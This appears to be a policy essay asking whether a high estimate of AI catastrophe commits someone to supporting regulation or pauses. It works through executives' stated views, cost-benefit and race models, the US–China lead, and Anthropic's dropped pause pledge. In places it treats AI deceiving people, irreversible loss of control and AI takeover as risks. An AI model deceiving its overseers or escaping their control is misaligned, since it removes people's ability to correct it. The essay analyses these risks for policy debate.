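By 2015 Altman was saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement, so his policy matched his stated fears. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 he told senators that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous. His account of the danger had softened too, so he is not a clear example of someone who fears catastrophe but opposes regulation. By mid-2025, according to The New York Times, he was arguing that the major advances would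 be gradual and manageable.

After the attack on Hugging Face he became more worried again. He told a podcast in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Gold reported, and in September he agreed with Amodei. His worry about risk and his support for restraint have risen and fallen roughly together. Either a sincere change of mind or a change in what OpenAI stood to lose would explain this. He has been vaguer about the remedy than he was in 2023. In September he promised to give outside evaluators the access that Amodei had proposed, which a company can do without any law.

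Musk has changed his stated views the least. He has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20%, without specifying how much of that is extinction, and has argued for regulating AI before it is too late. He supported the pause in 2023 and SB 1047 in 2024. When he endorsed Amodei's essay, he also reshared one of his 2023 posts and added that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

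Musk's statements suggest that he supports AI regulation, but his conduct makes this less clear. He founded an AI company, xAI, the same year he signed the pause letter. He then spent heavily to elect Trump, who on his first day back in office repealed President Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. Musk also briefly led the administration's drive to cut spending and regulation. He may have backed Trump for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

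Amodei's record is the most useful because his estimate of the risk stayed fairly steady while the policies he supported changed. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests, including third-party tests, before public release. By 2025 he was asking for little beyond transparency rules and controls on exporting chips. For the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic called on governments to make companies' safety plans transparent. That June he opposed a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but he wanted a disclosure standard from Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation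 'too blunt'*. In January 2026 he warned that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but his remedies were still chip controls, safety research and transparency rules.

In June 2026, Amodei again called for stronger rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed a requirement that the most powerful models be tested by outside experts for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. This is close to licensing, and to what he had recommended to the Senate in 2023. He changed his mind largely because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown how serious the risks to cybersecurity already were.

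Amodei gave two reasons for having settled for transparency rules in the meantime. The first was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law would probably have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that in a rigid list of requirements, the ones that barely matter can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 for the same reason. The second reason was that transparency rules and similar measures had felt like "all that was possible" politically.

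If strong rules would have failed in 2024, Amodei was right not to want them then, but if they were merely unattainable, he may have wanted them all along. He had asked for them in his 2023 testimony, and his own account of why he stopped, written years later as a chief executive, isn't enough to establish the reason.

On November 30, Anthropic's CEO published a sequel to his September essay. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wanted companies to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, and the government to be able to block anything too dangerous. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believed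 that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely, although the company had already dropped a formal pledge to halt.

Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thought that even the good practices Anthropic wanted rivals to copy were "still woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence was making its rivals race too.

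Amodei still rates the risk high, but the rule he now opposes is a pause. A year earlier he was also holding back from anything close to licensing because, by his own account, he was waiting until the dangers were definite enough to write into a law. He wrote in June that governments may need more aggressive measures if the most powerful systems come to look less like aircraft and more like material for nuclear weapons. When someone with a high p(doom) thinks this way, their opposition to a particular rule is provisional, and new evidence can reverse it without changing their p(doom).

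Three heads of AI companies are not a representative sample. Other people's views have moved in the opposite direction, including Matthew Barnett's between 2024 and 2026.

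## Does a high risk estimate commit someone to supporting regulation?

A high p(doom) gives someone a good reason to look for a rule that would lower the risk. Whether they should support a particular rule depends on its downsides and on its marginal effect, which is the difference between the risk expected with the rule and without it.

### The marginal effect of a rule

Call the risk of catastrophe without the rule p₀ and the risk with it p₁. Let V be the value of a good outcome compared with a catastrophe, and let K be everything the rule costs, such as lost growth or medicines that arrive late. The rule is worth having only if

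(p₀ − p₁)V > K

The left side is the reduction in risk multiplied by what humanity stands to lose. If the rule would raise the risk, the left side is negative, and the rule is a bad idea even if it costs nothing.

Suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if it worked and raise the risk by 6 points if it backfired, perhaps by handing the lead to a careless rival or giving a government too much power. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the law would add 1 point of risk on average (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4). It would need a 60% chance of working to break even, since 0.6 × 4 equals 0.4 × 6. Neither result depends on how high the risk was to begin with.

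Suppose Anna puts the risk at 10% and gives this law an 80% chance of working, so she expects it to cut the risk to 8%. Ben puts the risk at 50% and gives the law a 40% chance of working, so he expects it to raise the risk to 52%. If the law's other downsides are small, Anna should support it and Ben should oppose it, even though his risk estimate is five times hers.

Some real people reason like Ben. One forum commenter said their risk estimate applied only if AI went unregulated, and that with regulation they suspected "an extremely high probability of doom". The commenter agreed that regulation should slow the work that makes AI more powerful, but thought it would hurt alignment research more, because that research was much more fragile. Someone else in the discussion expected doom by default and thought no law with a realistic chance of passing would help, because nobody had an alignment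 method good enough for a law to require. For that person, p₀ and p₁ are both high and about equal, so even a rule with minor drawbacks isn't worth adopting.

P(doom) still matters somewhat, because it limits how much a rule can reduce the risk. A risk of 3% cannot fall by 4 points. The effect of a rule may also depend on the starting risk. Suppose a rule prevents one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened, but causes a catastrophe in one in ten of the futures that would have gone well. Someone at 80% expects the rule to remove 8 points of risk and add 2, lowering the total by 6. Someone at 10% expects it to remove 1 point and add 9, raising the total by 8. They agree about what the rule does, but the more worried person supports it and the other opposes it.

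This may be part of what Richard Ngo had in mind when he doubted that people with a p(doom) of 10% and people above 80% were still natural allies. It also fits the polls, in which worried people usually favored regulation more. A high p(doom) makes someone more likely to support regulation but doesn't commit them to it.

### Should pessimists avoid risky interventions?

The principle that Ngo borrowed from Scott Garrabrant implies that even people who are almost certain of catastrophe should hesitate to support drastic laws. If they are right, a catastrophe will probably happen whatever they do, so they should choose what turns out well if they are wrong.

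For example, a pessimist might be 90% sure of a theory on which the risk is 99%, and think the risk is only 10% if the theory is wrong. Her p(doom) is therefore about 90%. A drastic law would lower the risk from 99% to 98% if her theory is right, but raise it from 10% to 25% if it is wrong. Weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, the law removes 0.9 percentage points of risk and adds 1.5, so she should oppose it despite her pessimism.

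The result depends on the law doing almost no good if she is right. If the law lowered the risk from 99% to 95%, it would save 3.6 points and she should support it.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point in his reply to Ngo, in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. He wrote that he had said only that regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible. He argued that anyone who rules it out for that reason would also have to rule out surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it. The comparison is fair if the patient really is dying and the operation has a decent chance of saving them. Ngo could answer that if the pessimists are wrong about the danger, regulation is like surgery on a fairly healthy patient.

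Garrabrant warned specifically against big unilateral actions. A law that a legislature passes after public debate depends less on one person's judgement than something an activist does alone, so his warning seems to apply less to laws. It might apply better to a company that builds superintelligence without asking anyone.

Kokotajlo accepted that regulation could backfire. He told Ngo that he had many times brought up regulatory capture, in which rules or agencies end up serving the regulated companies. He thought he had even called it the most likely outcome, and it had made him seriously question whether his own work was helping. He opposed increasing AI regulation in general and wanted only targeted rules that he expected to work. His minimal proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish their reasons for believing that those systems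 have the intended goals. Ngo mainly objected to much stronger measures.

### What a year's delay costs

A transparency rule imposes little burden, but a pause would delay whatever good AI can do. In the same comments, Matthew Barnett argued that if the risk is around 10%, a rule that appreciably delays AI has a large chance of causing the early deaths of people alive now, "including our family and friends". He knew some people would call this selfish, but thought morality can be partial.

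Kokotajlo asked Barnett whether he would then accept a pause of one year but not of ten, and Barnett calculated how much a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk. Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of people died each year. If advanced AI would have saved them, a one-year pause would result in the deaths of 0.7% of everyone alive, while a catastrophe would kill everyone. So the pause helps people now living only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. In the inequality, V is everyone alive and K is 0.7% of them.

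The calculation's main assumption is that advanced AI would soon end most deaths. If AI could prevent only half of them, the bar would fall to 0.35 points. The calculation also assumes that pausing AI for a year would delay the cures by a year, although doctors could keep using existing AI for medical research during the pause. Finally, it counts every death equally. The people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, whereas extinction would kill children too, so counting lost years of life instead would lower the bar further. That adjustment would mostly disappear if AI gave old and young people the same very long life.

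Kokotajlo accepted that, for people who mostly care about those now alive, a pause would have to improve the chances of a good outcome by more than 0.7 percentage points, and he thought it would easily do so. His initial guess, which he called unstable, was that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve those chances by at least 10 percentage points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. He would have supported it even for the sake of an elderly relative who might die of cancer while waiting.

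Barnett replied that his own p(doom) was not much higher than 10%, so hardly any measure could lower it by that much. He thought a pause could plausibly meet the 0.7-point threshold, but he was sceptical of people's explanations of how it would make AI safer. Another commenter added that the relevant figure was the risk if someone builds AGI, which is higher than the overall p(doom) when there is a chance that nobody builds it.

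The length of the pause also matters. On Kokotajlo's figures, one year would cut the risk by 10 points and ten years by 20. Ordinary deaths over the ten years would offset about 7 of those 20 points, so the long pause is worth having too. Suppose someone with Barnett's p(doom) thought one year would cut the risk by 1 point and ten years by 2. That person should narrowly support the short pause and oppose the long one.

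Kokotajlo has since asked for a lot more time. In July 2026 his research group, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. By the standard he accepted in 2024, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points to be justified.

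How much a delay lowers the risk depends on how much protection safety research produces in that time, and nobody has measured this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explores this unknown with a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and doing safety research. In the model, going at full speed takes the company from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research at first, then catches up on development with whatever share it needs, the risk falls to 8% and no milestone arrives more than a year late. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

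By Barnett's standard, a fall of 67 points would easily justify a one-year delay. The delay would still be justified if safety research were roughly 30% less productive than in Gan's main scenario. But Gan took that scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75%, so the result shows what follows from Kokotajlo's view and is not independent evidence for it.

If safety research achieved nothing, a slowdown would increase the risk. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which doesn't depend on how long the company takes to do it. A slowdown would add months of exposure to existing models without making the next step any safer. A pause can therefore raise the risk even if no regulator makes a mistake and no rival takes advantage. This is a strong reason to take seriously Barnett's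 question about how a pause would help.

### Charles Jones: how much risk is growth worth?

AI might also make people far richer, and a rule that delays AI would delay those gains. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for them. In his models, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

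In the simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and society has to decide when to stop. An American today values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, so they have more to lose. The best time to stop is when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

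In Jones's model, how long society should use the AI depends on a number economists call γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, however rich they already are. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses value much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, even when γ is 1. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

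A second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble, which society takes at the moment it adopts AI. Jones worked out the highest risk worth taking for three kinds of benefit:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

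When γ is 2 or 3, consumption can raise a person's well-being only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life can justify a larger risk. In the last column, the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and makes a one-in-four chance of extinction acceptable. To the individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths, so a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other.

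Economists usually take γ to be above 1, which implies that society should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) confirms this general pattern in a model where the risk of extinction rises as consumption grows.

This matters for people whose case against a pause rests on AI's benefits to people alive today. Barnett lists faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. On Jones's figures, only the medical progress comes close to justifying a large risk, unless γ is near 1. Jones also notes that poor people gain more than rich people from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble for it. In slides from November, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs simply aren't very averse to risk, which would help explain why some people who think the danger is high keep building AI.

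Jones compares using AI with never using it. Someone who would take a 25% risk rather than live without advanced AI may still prefer to wait a few years and take a 10% risk. Jones acknowledges this and says his calculations apply once waiting can no longer make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to let society pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pause was optimal under some assumptions.

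Some rules cost less than a pause. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios he considered, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing. So a person could find a large gamble on AI acceptable and still support expensive safety testing, provided the testing worked.

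### Nick Bostrom: when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom does count the harm of waiting. He became well known for his warnings about existential risk, but in 2026 he compared superintelligence to surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary ageing and illness, which kill 170,000 people a day. Kokotajlo had also used a surgery analogy, but he used it to defend regulation, with AI as the disease.

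He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

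These limits are not a case against waiting, because waiting could make the operation safer. So Bostrom also calculates the delay that would give people now alive the most expected years of life. It depends on the risk of launching today and on how fast safety research reduces that risk:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
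| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. According to the top row, someone who thinks safety research is useless should want no delay even if the risk is 80%. Such a person can consistently have a very high p(doom) and oppose a pause.

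The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, which he sets at 2.5% to get an average of 40 remaining years. That is more than three times the 0.7% that Barnett used. The real figure is low because the world's population is fairly young, and it will rise as the people now alive grow older. Bostrom's assumption therefore greatly overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting.

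If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 points of risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have saved four-fifths of them, so waiting also loses 2 points. The gain and the loss are almost equal from the start, which is why the best delay is only eight months. With an annual death rate of 0.7%, the same formula gives a best delay of about 12 years. That is somewhat too long, because death rates would rise as people aged, but it is still far longer than eight months. For a risk of 10%, close to Barnett's estimate in 2024, the lower death rate raises the best delay from zero to more than five years. At 5%, launching immediately is still best.

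The best length of delay also depends on other assumptions in the model. Longer delays make sense if people care less about years in the distant future, since the centuries of extra life are then worth less, and shorter delays make sense if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and being ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Kokotajlo proposed something similar in 2024, a pause right around the time of AGI.

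Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading AI company to pause while it is ahead of its competitors, since this needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He sees more ways for a government moratorium to go wrong, including by lasting too long. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom thought it reckless of Bostrom to publish the case for speed first and leave future generations for a later paper that might never appear. He also doubted that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He expected most ordinary people to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is only his guess, but Bostrom's figures do depend on people valuing very long lives highly.

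Haggstrom also objects that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, even if the odds favor building it. Someone who accepts this could support a law that stops companies from going ahead on their own, whatever the best launch date turns out to be. However, a ban would also impose a choice on people who would rather take the risk than die of old age.

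In a reply to critics, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse considering only existing people as an overall view, though it might be part of a more plausible one.

### Counting future generations

Longtermists think improving the distant future is a key moral priority. For them, V is enormously larger, because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as kill everyone now alive. Barnett cites an estimate by Bostrom that humanity could eventually support far more than 10²³ lives if it spread through space, compared with the few billion people alive today.

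This makes the harm from delay almost irrelevant. If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, so Barnett's threshold of 0.7 points per year would no longer apply.

Barnett does not accept this reasoning for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the universe empty, but AIs that replaced humanity might fill it. He said in 2024 that AIs with goals of their own would probably have moral value, and if so, much of the future's value would survive an AI takeover. The argument for delay would then rest mainly on what happens to people, and the lives lost during a pause would again count against it. Someone who thinks a universe run by such AIs would be worth little has no reason to accept this argument.

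In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and goes to zero as people come to value the future as much as the present. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys longer lives. In a simpler example from Jones, AI doubles the length of every life, so twice as many people are alive at any time, and someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

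But this result also comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A ten-year pause would deny longer lives to people who die during those ten years, but everyone born later would still have them. So Jones's longtermist case for accepting a large risk counts against a permanent ban but gives little reason to oppose a delay.

Barnett can consistently oppose a pause that he expects to work if too many people would die waiting for it to end. A longtermist who regards an AI takeover as the loss of nearly everything cannot easily do that. To oppose the pause, they have to believe that it would leave the risk unchanged or raise it, or that it would never end.

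## Do they think regulation would hand the lead to less careful rivals?

Some do, arguing that a pause could raise the risk if careless developers kept going while careful ones stopped. They mostly apply this argument to rules that restrain only one company or country, and several conclude that the rules should cover everybody.

The argument is that an American law mainly restrains companies that work in America. If it stops them from training a dangerous model, a company elsewhere can still train it, and researchers and investors may move to wherever the work is legal. The careful developers then fall behind and lose both their influence over industry standards and the extra time their lead gave them for safety work, and somebody less careful builds superintelligence.

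Suppose a careful AI developer and a careless one each have a 50% chance of winning the race. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the careful one wins and 30% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 22.5%. A law then cuts the careful developer's risk to zero but slows it so much that it wins only 18% of the time. The overall risk rises to 24.6%, because the careless developer now wins 82% of the time. But if the careless developer's risk were only 20%, the same law would lower the overall risk from 17.5% to 16.4%. In this example, the law backfires only if the careless developer's risk is above about 23%.

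In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, wrote that a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have ambiguous effects on the risk of catastrophe. It might drive development into places with laxer rules. Factories would also keep making AI chips during the pause, so progress would be faster once it ended. If the available computing power doubled every year, for instance, a company could, after a three-year pause, train a model with eight times as much as the last one. That would skip the intermediate models, which might have shown what was going wrong.

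The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips while they couldn't train on them. A rule could also prevent it, for example by limiting how fast training runs may grow, an option Christiano mentioned. Despite his doubts about one kind of pause, he thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some hardware production would reduce the risk significantly. He also thought governments that shared his view of the danger should already have domestic rules that would often cause temporary pauses, such as a requirement to add protective measures before training a larger model.

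Another version of the argument is about timing. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying them to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called today's models a "gold mine" for safety research. If safety research is most productive near the frontier, a leading company that has to stop loses its most useful months, and a rival that cares less about safety reaches the next models first.

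But Amodei concluded from this that companies should slow down now, since they finally have something worth studying. A ban on training stronger models would also still let researchers study the existing ones. The argument is therefore a good reason not to pause too early, but a much weaker reason never to pause.

### Modelling the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the argument into a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build superintelligence first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), competition in this model pushes the teams to skimp on safety, most of all when they are nearly level in the race. Having more teams makes a catastrophe more likely in the model, and so does knowing too much about a rival's progress.

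The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which adding firms also makes the race more dangerous. Its firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while continuing to build it.

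Roussel and colleagues thought the 2016 model left something out. It treated a catastrophe as no worse than complete defeat by a rival, which is a strange assumption for anyone who fears extinction. They built a model of two states without it. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The outcome depends on four quantities:

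- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead, which determines its chance of winning if both behave alike.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against how good a safe victory would be. Both states suffer it, whoever causes it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead or a sprint improves a state's chances. The higher it is, the less they help.

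Each state then chooses to pause or to race. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% to cover both extinction, for which surveys of researchers give a median of about 5%, and other disasters such as a permanent loss of control. A state that pauses can still win, and causes no catastrophe if it does, so "pausing" here is closer to developing AI slowly and very safely than to giving it up.

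A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races while the other pauses, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or 82%. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

Pausing is better if this is less than 0.5, which happens when C is above about 1.6. So a state should join a rival in pausing if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a victory would be good.

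Pausing alone is much harder to justify. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The pause lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win, and its victory would still carry a 15% risk. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

The two thresholds give three of the model's four outcomes. If C is below 1.6, both states race, although both would be better off if both paused. If C is above 8.9, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they have a trust problem, since each wants to do whatever the other does.

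In the fourth outcome, the weaker state races alone. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. The leader should pause even if its rival races once C is above about 1.4, because it would still win 62% of the time. The weaker state should race against a paused leader unless C is above about 3.6. So if C is 2, the leader pauses and the weaker state tries to overtake it.

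The formulas also show what happens to the thresholds for two equal states when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 50% risk from racing | always | C above 73 |

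Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations someone always wins, so a higher σ means that winning depends more on luck and less on speed.

The last row is the most relevant to people with a high p(doom). If racing leads to catastrophe half the time, a state should always pause when its rival does, but it has far less reason to pause alone. This is because the model is built on the assumption that developers who take more risk also go faster. A state that paused against such a reckless rival would win less than 1% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe would stay at almost 50%. If that assumption is right, greater worry about AI strengthens the case for pausing together but weakens the case for pausing alone.

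A higher cost of catastrophe, C, favours pausing in every version of the model. When the winner takes everything, C measures how much worse extinction is than losing to China, relative to how much better winning is than losing. Under the first set of assumptions, someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good should want to pause alone, even if the two sides are evenly matched.

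So to justify racing, a person who fears catastrophe must also believe something about the rival. They might think it would carry on regardless and nobody could check whether it had stopped. They might expect it to be more careless than their own side, whereas Roussel and colleagues give both sides the same 15%. Or they might think losing to it would be nearly as bad as extinction, which makes C small.

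### How far ahead is the United States?

A country with a bigger lead can spend more time on safety without falling behind. In late 2025 Astral Codex Ten estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year later Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

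The lead is therefore probably under a year. Many rules would delay companies by much less than that. A duty to publish a safety plan, for example, hardly delays anyone. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial". Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period of up to 90 days. If it delayed companies by the full 90 days, it could use up a quarter to a half of the lead, and repeating it for each new model might use up the rest. A national pause of several years would almost certainly last longer than the lead.

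Rules can also lengthen the lead. The Indian Express reports that Amodei, who opposes any slowdown that lets China overtake, wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect American models better against theft. People who take the race seriously therefore often want the government to do more to protect the lead, so that it can regulate AI at home without losing it.

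Slowing AI development in America might also slow it in China. Astral Codex Ten noted that most advances in either country soon spread to the other or get stolen. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* makes a similar point against American companies that cite China as their main reason for opposing regulation. If China can copy each breakthrough, a permanent race gives America no lasting advantage. But Chinese companies that caught up by copying could still go further.

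Scott Alexander thought China was following a strategy observers call "fast follow". On his account, it accepts being one or two years behind in AI models for about a decade while it learns to make better chips. Meanwhile, it tries to get ahead in using AI, for instance in factories, robots and drones. He inferred that China's leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would be more worried about America building it first.

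There is some evidence against this. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the announcement as a reason not to stop alone. However, the roadmap reflects one company's ambitions, which are not the same as government policy.

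If Alexander is right, China is less likely to overtake a paused America, but a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence also has little reason to sign a treaty against it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes an early reaction to Amodei's September proposal from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A newspaper's reaction is fairly weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in negotiations.

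Chinese officials have similar grounds for doubting America. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* quotes him as not wanting restrictions that would leave America in second place. Someone in Beijing who worried about AI could make the same argument against pausing as someone in Washington.

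### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Companies can also use the argument to explain why they won't restrain themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise on February 24, 2026.

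Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and the more responsible ones could no longer do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

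Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its test results had often been too ambiguous to show whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models, such as protecting them from the best state-backed hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

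Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, gave his own view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He denied that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting. He thought that some companies not far behind the leaders would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity. He also doubted that a pause would alarm the public. There might be a long period when Anthropic could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous, and if it paused then, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

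Karnofsky had another objection to the pledge that had little to do with rivals. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, because admitting that it was could force the company to stop. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted its researchers to be able to describe the risk honestly without triggering a pause. This is a better reason for changing the pledge than competition, since it would apply even if every rival were careful. The pressure he described is also rather worrying, because the company was assessing its own safety.

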